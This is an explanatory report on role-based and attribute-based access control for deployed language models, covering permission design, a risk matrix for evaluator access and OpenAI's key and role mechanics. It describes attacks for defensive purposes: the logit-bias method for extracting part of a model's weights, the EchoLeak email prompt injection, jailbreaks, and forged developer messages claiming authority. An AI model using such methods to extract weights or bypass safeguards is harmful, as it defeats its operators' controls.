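# Role-based access control for developers, testers and outside users of deployed language models

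## What is role-based access control, and who are the parties around a deployed model?

Role-based access control is a method for deciding what each person may do with a computer system. An administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as cashier or auditor, and then assigns people to those roles. When someone changes jobs, the administrator changes their role, and their permissions change with it. The idea dates to the shared computers of the 1970s. A company that serves a large language model, a program that produces text and code in answer to written requests, also has to decide what each person may do with it. This is difficult because the same model can do both harmless and dangerous work through the same interface.

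Suppose four people ask a deployed model for a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to break into a system, for a flaw that the software's maker has already announced. They are a member of the public, a security professional whose identity and line of work the company providing the model has checked, an outside evaluator whom the company has asked to test the model, and an employee who tests it internally. If the model refuses all four, the professional cannot show a client that its server is open to attack, and the two testers learn that the safeguards held once but not what the model could do without them. If it answers all four, anyone with an account can attack servers whose owners have not yet installed the fix. An evaluator must face the same safeguards as the public to test whether they hold, but somebody has to remove them to test what the model can do without them. The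 right response depends on who is asking and for what job, and the text of the request is poor evidence of either.

### The classical model

*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) gave the idea a compact mathematical form. The term still meant different things in different products, so Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2000) proposed a unified standard. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) worked out the proposal in detail. An American national standard followed in 2004. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists it as ANSI/INCITS 359-2004.

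The model has four sets: users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S. A user is a person, though both papers allow for autonomous programs in the same place. A role is a job function with some authority attached. A permission is an approval to perform an operation on an object, so "use the model" is too vague to be one, while "send requests to the unreleased version" will do. A session is a stretch of work by one user, who switches on some or all of the roles he or she holds. Two relations tie the sets together:

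- UA ⊆ U × R, which records who holds which role
- PA ⊆ P × R, which records which permission belongs to which role

Both are many-to-many. If roles(s) is the set of roles active in session s, the user of that session has the permissions

perms(s) = ⋃ { p | (p, r) ∈ PA }, taken over every r in roles(s).

Now put the four people in. Ana is the member of the public, Boris the security professional, Chen the outside evaluator and Dita the internal tester. Suppose the company recognises five permissions:

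- p1: send requests to the released model with every safeguard on
- p2: send requests to the released model with the filter on hacking requests relaxed
- p3: send requests to the unreleased version
- p4: send requests to a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests
- p5: change the filter settings of an account

Then the company's whole policy fits in two lines:

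UA = {(Ana, public), (Boris, vetted), (Chen, evaluator), (Dita, tester)}

PA = {(p1, public), (p1, vetted), (p2, vetted), (p1, evaluator), (p3, evaluator), (p1, tester), (p3, tester), (p4, tester), (p5, filter administrator)}

Ana's session has only {p1}, so the filter blocks her request for the exploit. Boris has {p1, p2}, so the filter allows the same request from him. Chen has {p1, p3} and can see how the safeguards treat Ana, but not what the model would write without them. Dita has {p1, p3, p4} and can see both. If Boris leaves the profession, an administrator only has to delete the pair (Boris, vetted).

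The permission p1 appears four times in PA, and a role hierarchy removes the repetition. A hierarchy is a partial order on roles, written ≥, in which a senior role inherits every permission of its juniors. With vetted ≥ public, evaluator ≥ public and tester ≥ public, PA needs to list p1 only once, for public. A user may also open a session with only a junior role active. Dita can draft a memo with only the public role active, so she cannot reach the helpful-only model by mistake. This extends least privilege, the rule that a role holds only the permissions its work requires, by letting users limit each session to the permissions its task requires.

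A role hierarchy can also give people permissions their work doesn't require. For example, a head of department placed above the tester role automatically inherits p4. Sandhu and colleagues describe the same problem with test engineers who had good reason to keep unfinished work from their project supervisor. Their solution was to put the permissions for that work in a private role, from which the supervisor's role does not inherit.

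Separation of duty prevents any one person from holding, or using together, permissions that would let them act unchecked. Ferraiolo and colleagues write each such rule as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is at least 2. In the static form, no user may be assigned to n or more roles from the set. For example, a firm might bar anyone from holding three of the four roles in its purchasing process. The pair ({tester, filter administrator}, 2) would keep Dita from ever holding p5. The dynamic form restricts only the roles a user has active at the same time. In their example, a cashier who is also authorised as cashier supervisor must drop the cashier role before taking up the supervisor role, which forces the cash drawer shut.

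Under the dynamic rule alone, Dita could relax the filter on her own account as administrator in the morning and use that account as a tester in the afternoon. The rule prevents this only if leaving a role also closes the work done in it. Unlike a cash drawer, a relaxed filter stays that way unless somebody builds the service to reset it.

Hierarchies can also conflict with exclusions, as when a supervisor inherits from two roles that exclude each other. In 1996, Sandhu and colleagues left each organisation to decide whether this broke the rule. The 2001 proposal settled the question for static separation by counting inherited roles along with assigned ones. Another weakness is harder to fix with rules. All of these constraints apply to user identifiers, and Sandhu and colleagues point out that they break down when one person has two. A service that opens an account for any new email address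 has this problem with the public, though not with its own employees.

Role-based access control also doesn't guarantee a good policy. A security officer can configure it so that every role violates least privilege. It doesn't control sequences of operations either. Sandhu and colleagues put these outside its scope, giving the steps from purchase requisition to purchase order as an example. This gap is serious for a language model because a person can ask for an exploit in pieces, each of which is permitted.

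Sandhu and colleagues hold that finding out what permissions a role has should be about as easy as finding out who holds it, and they use this requirement to distinguish a role from a group of users. The 2001 proposal is less strict. It requires a conforming system to be able to list the members of a role, but makes listing the role's permissions optional. A company could therefore meet the proposal and still be unable to give an inspector, on demand, a list of everything its testers can access.

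### Identity, roles and attributes

Everything so far assumes that the service has correctly identified Boris. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes authentication, which verifies that whoever presents an identifier is entitled to use it, from authorisation, which is the decision to permit or deny what they then ask for. Authentication for a model usually uses a password or an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. A thief who has Boris's key is authenticated as Boris and gets p2, even though UA and PA are correct.

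Even when the user really is Boris, his role is coarse. It identifies him as a security professional but doesn't specify whose server he means to break into. Hospitals have the same problem. NIST's FAQ about the standard includes an objection that the role of doctor isn't enough to open a patient's chart, because the doctor must also be that patient's attending doctor.

Attribute-based access control handles such cases by checking each request against a written policy when it arrives. The policy can combine attributes of the requester, attributes of the object and conditions such as time or location. A rule for Boris might permit exploit code if the requester is a vetted user, the purpose is a penetration test (an attack that the owner has ordered), the target belongs to a client who has consented in writing, and the date falls within the contract. The role is then one attribute among several.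 Roles alone could express the same policy, but only with a separate role for every combination. Three purposes, forty clients and twelve monthly periods would require 1,440 roles, most with a single member. Hu and colleagues call this by its common name, "role explosion".

The drawback is that someone has to vouch for each attribute. The service reads the time from its own clock and the role from its own records, but the purpose usually comes from the person who wants the exploit. Hu and colleagues suggest storing a measure of confidence with each attribute, based on who supplied it, how fresh it is and how often it is checked, and using that measure in the access decision. A purpose typed into a chat window would score close to zero, while a signed contract on file would score higher.

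### What a deployed model consists of

A permission applies to a particular thing, and "the model" can mean several things. Ana's request first reaches the serving system, the company's computers that receive requests, check keys, run the model and return answers. The serving system places a system prompt before her words, which gives standing instructions, in ordinary text, about how the model should behave in this product. System-level safeguards, which are classifiers and filters outside the model, screen her request and the answer. The answer comes from the weights, the very large set of numbers fixed by training. The weights also contain trained refusals, the model's learned tendency to decline certain requests.

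The model may also call tools, which are programs that search the web, run code or send mail, and some of their actions are hard to reverse. Logs record what was sent and received. Some models also write out hidden reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, withholds that reasoning from users and customers, except perhaps in summary. An evaluator's permission to read this reasoning is separate from permission to send requests.

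Permission p2 relaxes a filter but leaves the weights unchanged, so Boris's request may pass the filter and still be refused by the model because of its training. Only p4, which gives access to a different set of weights, avoids that refusal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise separates the model from the product around it, which includes monitoring and policy enforcement.

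All of this assumes that the weights stay on the company's machines. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement, in which users interact with the model through an interface and don't get a copy of it. He distinguishes use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, from controls on modification and reproduction, which stop people from altering or copying the system to get around the use controls. A company that publishes its weights gives up most of these controls. Anyone can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the company cannot take the weights back. If the company keeps the weights, it can vet users, monitor use and withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe. Critics object that structured access concentrates power in the companies. Shevlane replies that other bodies could make the access decisions, or governments could regulate them.

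### The parties, and the two meanings of "developer"

Six kinds of party have dealings with a deployed model:

- The model developer trains and serves the model. Its staff includes engineers, administrators and people who investigate abuse.
- Internal testers are employees or contractors of the model developer who test the model before or after release.
- Application builders are customers who build products on the model through its programming interface, such as a shop's customer service chatbot.
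- Members of the public use the model developer's own product or an application builder's.
- Vetted users are outside customers who have passed checks on identity and purpose and work under fewer restrictions, often in tiers.
- Outside evaluators are independent of the model developer and test the model, by agreement or on their own initiative.

One person can be more than one of these parties. An application builder, for example, may be the only user of the product. The service cannot distinguish an evaluator who works without an agreement from a member of the public who asks unusual questions. Programs act for all of these parties, and Hu and colleagues insist that every program's operation must trace back to a person or organisation with the authority for it.

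The word "developer" refers to different parties in different documents. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the National Law Review. The *Model Spec* defines a developer as "a customer of the OpenAI API", meaning someone who builds applications. OpenAI is therefore a developer under the law, but in its own document it is mostly the company that developers buy from. A rule that "developers may switch off the filter" could apply to a few hundred employees of the company that trained the model or to every business that buys API access.

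### Account roles and message labels

The word "role" has a second meaning, and confusing the two is riskier. A model receives a conversation as a list of messages, and in the *Model Spec* each message has a "role" field with one of five values. "System" marks messages from OpenAI, "developer" those from the application builder, and "user" those from the end user. "Assistant" marks the model's earlier output, and "tool" the output of a program it has called. When instructions conflict, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Assistant and tool messages have no authority by default. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 revision of the *Model Spec*, but none of the listed changes concerns these labels.

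An account role determines what the serving system lets a caller do, while a message label determines how much weight the model should give a piece of text. Companies train their models to give some labels more weight than others. A caller's role does not determine which labels they use. Dita has the widest permissions of the four but might write only "user" messages, and anyone with an ordinary API account can write "developer" messages. The application sets the labels, and its builder can send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model never wrote. A developer message stating that the user is a licensed penetration tester therefore proves only that somebody with an account wrote it. The model cannot tell whether there is an end user separate from the application builder.

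In ordinary access control, a database looks up the caller's role before it returns a row. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model used in place of that check has no built-in way to tell who is asking, and may give an office clerk the medical summary meant for a clinician. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) expresses this gap in symbols. An ordinary model produces an answer y with probability P(y | x), where x is the request, but access control needs P(y | x, r), where r is the sender's role. The models in that paper receive r as a line of text before the request, so r is only as trustworthy as whoever can write that line.

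## Which actions on a model need separate permissions?

The five permissions in the example concern only requests and filters. A company that serves a model also has to decide who may see the model's internal scores, retrain it, connect it to a network or read its training data. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, describe each such decision by the aspect of the model (such as its weights or outputs), the style of access (sampling, inspecting, fine-tuning) and the group that gets access. These correspond to the object, operation and role in the classical model of role-based access control.

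According to Kembery and colleagues, generous access can make a model easier to jailbreak (trick past its safeguards), while restrictive access delays safety research and keeps people from adapting a model, for example to a language it handles badly. Experts have little data on the size of these effects.

### A matrix of access and risk

A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to match kinds of access with the harm each makes possible. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on individual consultations. The 39 experts who took part came from AI companies, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity and policy. Google, which decides how much access outsiders get to its own models, supported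 the project. The paper covers outside evaluators who test closed models under an agreement, so applying its framework to customers or staff requires extrapolation.

Hurel and colleagues distinguish seven types of access, and their matrix splits one of them, training and evaluation data, into two rows. The columns hold seven risks and one outcome:

- Model theft: getting a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers.
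- Capability reconstruction: learning enough about how the company built the model to build a similar one.
- Model manipulation: altering the model itself, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: getting past the safeguards of an unaltered model.
- Accidental exposure: leaking sensitive material by mistake.
- Credential compromise: stealing the keys or passwords of someone with access.
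- Access persistence: keeping access after the agreed period has ended.
- Weaponisation (the outcome): using the model's abilities to do real harm.

High (H) means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. Medium (M) means the access helps materially, and low (L) means it contributes indirectly. A dash marks combinations the taskforce treated as not applicable.

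| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and their results | M | L | – | H | M | L | M | M |
| Model internals, reading | H | M | – | M | M | H | M | – |
| Model internals, changing | M | – | H | H | H | M | M | H |
| Configuration | – | – | L | M | – | M | M | M |
| Training data | – | H | M | L | M | H | M | – |
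| Evaluation data and results | – | M | L | M | L | H | M | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | M | – | – | – | H |
| Computing infrastructure | M | L | M | L | M | M | H | H |

These ratings are expert judgements informed by published research and incidents. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They conclude that changing a model's internals is the riskiest type of access, but that every type carries some risk.

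The dashes are less reliable than the letters. Weaponisation has a dash against tools and connections, yet the taskforce's example of weaponisation is a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to automate break-ins that may have affected at least 17 organisations. The rows are also too broad to serve as permissions, because "Queries and their results" covers plain answers, token probabilities and raw reasoning, and a company can grant any of these without the others.

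### Requests and what comes back

Every user needs permission to send requests to the model. That permission is also enough for jailbreaking and distillation. A company can't withhold it from the people it means to serve, but it can limit how many requests they send and watch for patterns of misuse. Application builders also extend the permission to their own users, whom the company doesn't know. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page describes an optional field where builders can supply a stable identifier for each end user, which helps OpenAI trace abuse to one person behind a shared account.

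Besides text, a model can return token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Application builders can use these probabilities to see how close the model came to a different answer, and auditors can use them to check whether the company has changed the model without saying so. The probabilities also contain information about the model's weights.

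Raw reasoning helps evaluators test whether a model deceives or sabotages, because an answer can look innocent when the steps behind it do not. But competitors can train their own models on it, and it may contain harmful material that the final answer leaves out. For these reasons, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer return it in readable form, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026), but Panfilov and colleagues could still recover reasoning from all three companies' services in July 2026. Reasoning summaries can also require their own permission. In July 2025, Microsoft listed them as limited access for two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini.

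### Steering, retraining and unfiltering

Application builders need to write a system prompt, or a developer message, its current equivalent in OpenAI's interface, to turn a general model into a shop assistant or a tutor. Reading somebody else's prompt needs a separate permission. An evaluator may need a finished product's prompt to explain its behaviour, but an attacker can use it to word instructions that the product will obey. For this reason, Hurel and colleagues give configuration access a medium rating for jailbreaks.

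Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Builders use it to teach a model their own formats and subjects, and evaluators use it to test what the model could do if someone trained it for a harmful task. It can also weaken trained refusals. The taskforce puts fine-tuning in the same row as direct changes to the weights, and describes manipulation as a lasting change that affects all later users. That description does not fit a service where fine-tuning produces a private version that only the customer can call. Permission to fine-tune a private version should therefore be separate from permission to alter the version everybody uses.

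System-level safeguards have no row of their own. Hurel and colleagues list input and output filters under tools and connections, and changes to safety controls under changes to the internals. Permission p2, which relaxes one filter for Boris alone, fits neither row well. Security professionals and testers need such a permission, as the request for an exploit showed, but someone who misuses it can obtain whatever the filter was meant to block. It therefore makes sense to limit each grant to one filter, one account and a fixed period.

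A builder's control over its own checks is separate from control over the provider's safeguards. OpenAI lets builders add a moderation step to their requests and choose whether it blocks text or only scores it. Choosing only to score text should give a builder no power over the safeguards that OpenAI runs for its own protection.

### Internals, tools and data

Permission to run experiments on a model's weights inside the company's own machines should not include permission to export them. Evaluators who can read the weights, or the activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer), can look for the cause of a behaviour instead of guessing at it from examples. If they can also change activations, they can suppress a suspected cause and see whether the behaviour stops. But the company cannot take back weights once somebody has downloaded them. In February 2023 Meta gave approved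 researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, which soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Tools let a request do much more. Builders need them for products that book, search or write code, and evaluators cannot measure a model's hacking ability unless it can run programs. Tools also let outsiders reach the model indirectly. In the EchoLeak case of 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private files. OpenAI lets builders limit the model to certain tools, and advises them to check the arguments the model supplies before running a function, because the model may invent some. Running code in a sealed environment, reaching the internet and holding passwords for other systems are three separate permissions, and many tests need only the ability to run code.

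Training data lets an evaluator check whether a model had already seen the test questions. It also gives a competitor much of what they need to build a rival, hence the high rating for reconstruction. Companies guard it closely. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), from which the taskforce took its three levels of access, found no frontier company that appeared to have disclosed more than the lowest level requires. Evaluation results are less useful for building a rival, but they list the weaknesses that testers have found. An evaluator who checks a company's safety claim needs the results behind that claim and seldom needs the training data.

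Access to the machines that run the model also needs a separate permission, mainly for engineers. The taskforce rates the risk of stolen credentials and lingering access as high on these machines, and considers lingering access hardest to detect and revoke there.

### How token probabilities gave away part of a model

Until March 2024, paying customers of OpenAI could recover part of a model's weights by combining two ordinary features. One returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. The other, logit bias, let customers make up to 300 tokens more or less likely to appear by adding a number between −100 and 100 to their logits.

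Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, worked backwards from the last step of the computation. There the model has condensed the text so far into a list of h numbers, g. It multiplies g by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

z = W · g

The entries of z are the logits, and W is part of the weights. GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while h was typically a few thousand in models of the time.

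This difference in size leaks h, because every z is a mixture of the same h columns of W. In a toy model with five tokens and h = 2, each request returns a list of five logits, and every list is a mixture of the same two fixed lists. If the first two lists are independent, every later list is a combination of them, so counting the independent lists reveals h. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with h = 2,048, Carlini and colleagues counted 2,047 independent lists.

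The same lists also reveal W, up to a change of coordinates. If the lists are the columns of a matrix Q, a standard factorisation of Q yields W · G, where G is an unknown invertible h × h matrix. Carlini and colleagues proved that outputs alone cannot determine W exactly in a model of the usual design.

OpenAI's interface did not return logits, but logit bias made up for that. A large bias B on token i pushed it into the top five. Let R be the token that would have come first anyway, and let y be the reported log probabilities. Then

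z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

because softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit, and that amount cancels. Each request exposed four tokens in this way. To find h, a customer needed slightly more than h tokens for slightly more than h prompts, which for h = 2,048 comes to about 2,048 × 2,048 / 4, or roughly a million requests.

OpenAI approved the experiment in advance and confirmed the results. Extracting the final layers of two small models, ada and babbage, cost under $20 in total. For one version of gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers recovered only the hidden dimension, h, for about $200, and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost $2,000. They deleted the data afterwards. The experiment showed that a customer with permission only to send requests could read some of the weights, although the researchers obtained just one layer, with no obvious way to reach the next and no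 immediate practical use for it.

Removing the features would have hurt legitimate users. Carlini and colleagues mention using them to force output into a fixed format and to imitate fine-tuning. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026), Cohen, Samanta and colleagues have since improved models' results on mathematical and reasoning tests by learning a single set of biases, without changing the weights. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which independently reported the same leak, argued against changing the interfaces at all, because customers gain more from being able to detect model changes than providers lose.

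The recovery was about ten times cheaper with both features than with bias alone, so Carlini and colleagues suggested, among other defences, refusing requests that use both. This resembles dynamic separation of duty, but applies to features within a request instead of roles within a session. OpenAI instead changed how the features interact. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a customer reported that since 3 March bias still steered the output but no longer altered the reported probabilities. According to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, customers could now see twenty probabilities instead of five. Google also changed its interface.

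Later restrictions applied only to some models. In July 2025 Microsoft listed token probabilities and logit bias as unsupported on reasoning models. Customers reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that some models in the GPT-5 series returned an error message, while GPT-5.1 returned probabilities. OpenAI still documents up to twenty probabilities and the full range of bias, but warns that support differs between models.

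In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that most commercial providers now reveal only the probability of the token produced and no longer offer bias. This overstates OpenAI's restrictions, but the setup is a good test of a strict policy. Using those single probabilities and the service's response times, they estimated h for 32 open models with an average error of 23%. For models above three billion parameters, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% on average. They needed more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost over $200,000 at one dollar per million tokens, whereas finding the exact h of babbage had cost $2. The restrictions have made this information far more expensive to extract and the results much less precise, but they haven't prevented its extraction.

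Researchers have found other leaks in the features that remain. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed on OpenAI's and Google's services that 20 probabilities from one request are enough to tell which number format a model uses to compute its logits. Letting customers add a bias to the logits can also leak them, even when the service returns no probabilities, because computers round large and small numbers differently. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) proposes that the service keep this feature but subtract the largest logit from all of them before adding the customer's bias.

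Some leaks reveal information about the request rather than the model. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses token probabilities to recover a hidden prompt, so a user with permission to see them may also be able to read a system prompt. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top twenty logits predict, better than chance, details of the input that nobody had asked the model about. An administrator who lists permissions one by one will miss such effects. The list has to record which permissions are safe to combine, and someone has to update it when researchers find a new leak.

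### Controls and who is responsible for them

Hurel and colleagues propose controls for each risk and assign them either to the model developer or to the developer and the evaluator jointly. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls. These include environments from which nobody can export weights, to guard against theft, and interfaces that offer only what the evaluation needs, to limit the risk of reconstruction. They also include sandboxed fine-tuning to address jailbreak risk, hardware security keys to protect against stolen credentials, and credentials that expire automatically so that access does not linger.

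Most procedures are a joint duty, including session logs, security screening of evaluators' staff, time limits on adversarial testing, and checklists for ending access. The exception is capability reconstruction, where the model developer alone approves access and reviews query patterns. Contracts are always a joint duty. They cover the destruction of data, notice of breaches, and a deadline, set in hours, for reporting a dangerous capability, and they can protect evaluators who test in good faith.

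These controls leave out manipulation, although the taskforce considers changing a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. Sandboxed fine-tuning covers part of the gap, and separation of duty would cover more if one engineer had to propose a change to the served weights and another had to approve it. The contractual controls apply only to evaluators who have signed an agreement. For Ana, or for an evaluator who hasn't signed one, the company has to rely on technical controls, monitoring and its ordinary terms of use.

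### Who may do what

The table below is a synthesis, not any company's published policy. The columns for outsiders combine the taskforce's ratings with the practices described above. The two staff columns apply the principles of least privilege and separation of duty, and are not evidence of what companies do. "Outside evaluator" means an evaluator with an agreement. Evaluators without an agreement have the permissions of whatever account they hold.

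An asterisk marks a cell where practice differs between companies or models. For example, to give vetted users access to hacking help, a company can relax a filter, as for Boris, or offer a separate model. OpenAI's *Changelog* for November 2026 lists GPT-6 Cyber, a model for investigating software flaws that has its own setup procedure.

| Action | Public | Application builder | Vetted user | Outside evaluator | Internal tester | Model developer's engineers |
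|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send requests to the released model | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| See token probabilities | no | some models* | some models* | yes* | yes | yes |
| Read raw reasoning | no | no | no | for some tests* | yes | if the task needs it |
| Write the system prompt | no | own product | own product | yes | yes | yes |
| Fine-tune a private version | no | some models* | some models* | for some tests* | yes | yes |
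| Relax system-level safeguards | no | no | approved field only* | for the agreed test* | in isolation | named administrators |
| Read activations or weights | no | no | no | rarely, no export* | if the test needs it, no export | named staff |
| Change the served weights | no | no | no | no | no | two people together |
| Connect tools or networks | product's tools only | own tools | own tools | sealed environment* | sealed environment | if the task needs it |
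| Read training data | no | no | no | rarely* | if the test needs it | named staff |
| Read evaluation data and results | published results | published results | published results | for the claim under test* | yes | own project |
| Administer the serving machines | no | no | no | no | no | named staff |

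## How does a service decide what a given caller may do?

The service has to check its table of permissions on every request. Suppose Boris, the vetted security professional, has written a program that sends the model his request for an exploit. The company's servers receive a key, the name of a model, some messages and perhaps a list of tools. They have to look up everything else, such as who Boris is and what he may do, in the company's own records.

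### The path of one request

The service first authenticates the caller, usually by looking up the caller's key. Without this step it couldn't tell Boris from Ana, and would have to relax the hacking filter for both or for neither. A key is easy to copy and works until somebody revokes it. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes an alternative for programs. The program presents a signed token from an identity provider that the customer has registered, such as a cloud host, and receives a temporary access token, which lasts an hour in OpenAI's example.

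Next the service looks up the caller's roles. If it skipped this step, every valid key would carry the same permissions, and vetting Boris would have achieved nothing. A less serious problem occurs when the lookup returns out-of-date roles. OpenAI tells customers of its API platform to allow up to 30 minutes for a role change to take effect, so a contractor who loses a role at noon may still have its permissions at 12:25.

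The third check concerns the key itself. Boris may hold many permissions, but his program needs only one or two of them, and the key should carry no more than that. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* describes what happened when keys had no such limit. New keys were "Unrestricted" by default, and for years Google had told website builders to paste certain keys, such as those for Maps, into the public source of their pages, because the keys only identified a project for billing. When someone in the same project switched on the interface to Gemini, Google's language model, the old keys could start working for Gemini too, without warning. A scan of an archive of web pages from November 2025 found 2,863 such keys, including some from major financial institutions and from Google. Anyone who copied one could read files the project had uploaded to Gemini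 and run up its bill. Google at first called this intended behaviour, then reclassified it as a bug and began blocking the exposed keys. Authentication had worked as designed, because the keys were genuine, but Google had no rule limiting a key issued for Maps to that service.

The service must then check the model name in the request against the caller's permissions before selecting the model version. Without this check, anyone who guesses the name of the unreleased version or the helpful-only model can call it. Leaving a model out of a menu doesn't replace the check, because a program can put any name in a request.

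Once it has a model, the service applies the safeguards for the caller's role. For Boris, it loads the relaxed setting for hacking requests and the standard setting for everything else. Without roles, the service would have to give Boris and Ana the same setting. If the lookup fails, the service should fall back on the strict setting, which engineers call failing closed. This delays Boris but prevents the failure from giving anyone extra permissions.

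A service can also limit which tools callers may use and how quickly they may send requests. Without a tool limit, a caller who should only receive text could have the model run code or send mail. Rate limits help protect against attacks that need volume, such as the one that measured a model's hidden dimension with about a million requests. OpenGateLLM, a French government gateway, limits requests or tokens per minute or per day for each role and model, according to its *Role, permissions and rate limitings*. A limit of 0 makes the model inaccessible to that role, so the quota table also works as an access list. A limit of "null" means no limit, and an administrator who meant to block the model could easily enter it by mistake. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) mentions caps on the credits that each role can spend. According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*,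 a project's spending limit doesn't stop requests unless somebody has turned on hard enforcement.

Finally, the service writes a log entry. If it doesn't, the company has no way to find out later whether the other steps worked.

### How OpenAI combines roles

OpenAI's platform shows what happens when one person holds several roles. Each customer has an organisation, divided into projects, and can create roles at either level. Staff get roles directly or through groups. Write O(u) for the organisation roles of user u, J(u, j) for that user's roles in project j, and perms(r) for the permissions of role r. In the dashboard, the website where customers manage their work, the user's permissions are

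D(u, j) = ⋃ { perms(r) | r ∈ O(u) ∪ J(u, j) }

A request made with a key k has to pass two tests. The key must carry the permission, and one of the user's project roles must grant it. If S(k) is the set of permissions on the key, the request can use

K(u, j, k) = S(k) ∩ ⋃ { perms(r) | r ∈ J(u, j) }

Take Emil, a contractor for a shop that is building a customer service chatbot. He holds two roles in the chatbot project, both of which OpenAI suggests as examples:

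- Model Tester = {list models, send requests, run evaluations}
- Model Engineer = {send requests, read and write files, fine-tune}

In the dashboard Emil has all five permissions. He then makes a key with the set {send requests, run evaluations, manage webhooks}, where a webhook is an automatic notice to another program. The key lets him do only the first two. It doesn't let him manage webhooks because neither of his roles grants that permission, and it doesn't give him access to files or fine-tuning because he didn't include those permissions in the key. Someone who stole the key therefore couldn't retrain the shop's model or read its files.

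The two formulas also count different roles, since the rule for keys refers only to project roles. If the shop had made Emil a Model Tester at the organisation level instead, his dashboard would look the same, but on a literal reading of OpenAI's rule his key could no longer run evaluations. But OpenAI also says that organisation roles apply in every project, so a customer who depends on this difference should test it. OpenAI recommends checking access from a non-owner account.

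### Why unions grant too much

Under a union rule, adding a role can never take a permission away. If Emil's manager makes him a Model Engineer for a week's work and forgets about it, he keeps the permission to fine-tune. If she later removes his Model Tester role to stop him using the model, he can still send requests, because Model Engineer grants that too. Each role is reasonable by itself, but the two together let Emil retrain the chatbot and then create or delete the tests that decide whether it is good enough. OpenAI advises customers to separate duties, but a union rule doesn't enforce that separation.

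Names can mislead as well. The built-in organisation "reader" can write files and start fine-tuning jobs.

ChatGPT workspaces, the version of ChatGPT that companies buy for their staff, follow a similar rule that is easier to misread. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* describes three states for most permissions in each role: On, Off and Default, which copies the setting of the whole workspace. A member has a permission if any of their roles allows it, so Off means only that this role doesn't grant it. Suppose an administrator creates a "no web search" role for contractors by setting web search to Off, and one contractor also has a research role that leaves it on Default. If the workspace setting is On, that contractor can still search the web. To override the ordinary roles, the administrator needs Lockdown Mode, a separate control that can restrict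 web search and other network features. Administrators also have a test page that shows which models a given member can use and which settings determine that access.

Defaults add to the problem. OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions* lists "All" as the default for a new key, so restricting a key takes extra work, which can go wrong. In the forum thread *Missing scopes*, a customer gave a key the two permissions that the program seemed to need and got an error about a third, which the menu didn't offer. Changing the key to "All" fixed it. This is only one complaint, but many people in a hurry would also switch to "All".

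OpenAI combines permissions in some cases, but not when a program exchanges a signed token for access. For these exchanges, an administrator writes a mapping that ties the program's outside identity to one account. If two mappings match, OpenAI rejects the exchange. A mistake therefore causes a failed request, which somebody will notice, rather than an excess permission, which can go unnoticed for years.

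### Projects and workspaces as boundaries

A project limits the damage from an excess permission. Keys, files and conversation threads each belong to one project, and members of other projects can't reach them. OpenAI advises giving contractors no organisation roles and adding them only to particular projects. In the notation above, O(Emil) = ∅, so D(Emil, j) = ∅ for every project j in which he has no role. Emil therefore has no permissions over payroll, even if he has too many over the chatbot.

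The boundary has a few gaps. Organisation owners can see every project. Every organisation also starts with a Default project, and OpenAI says other projects can use models customers fine-tune there. A company that trains a model on private records in the Default project therefore exposes that model to all its other teams.

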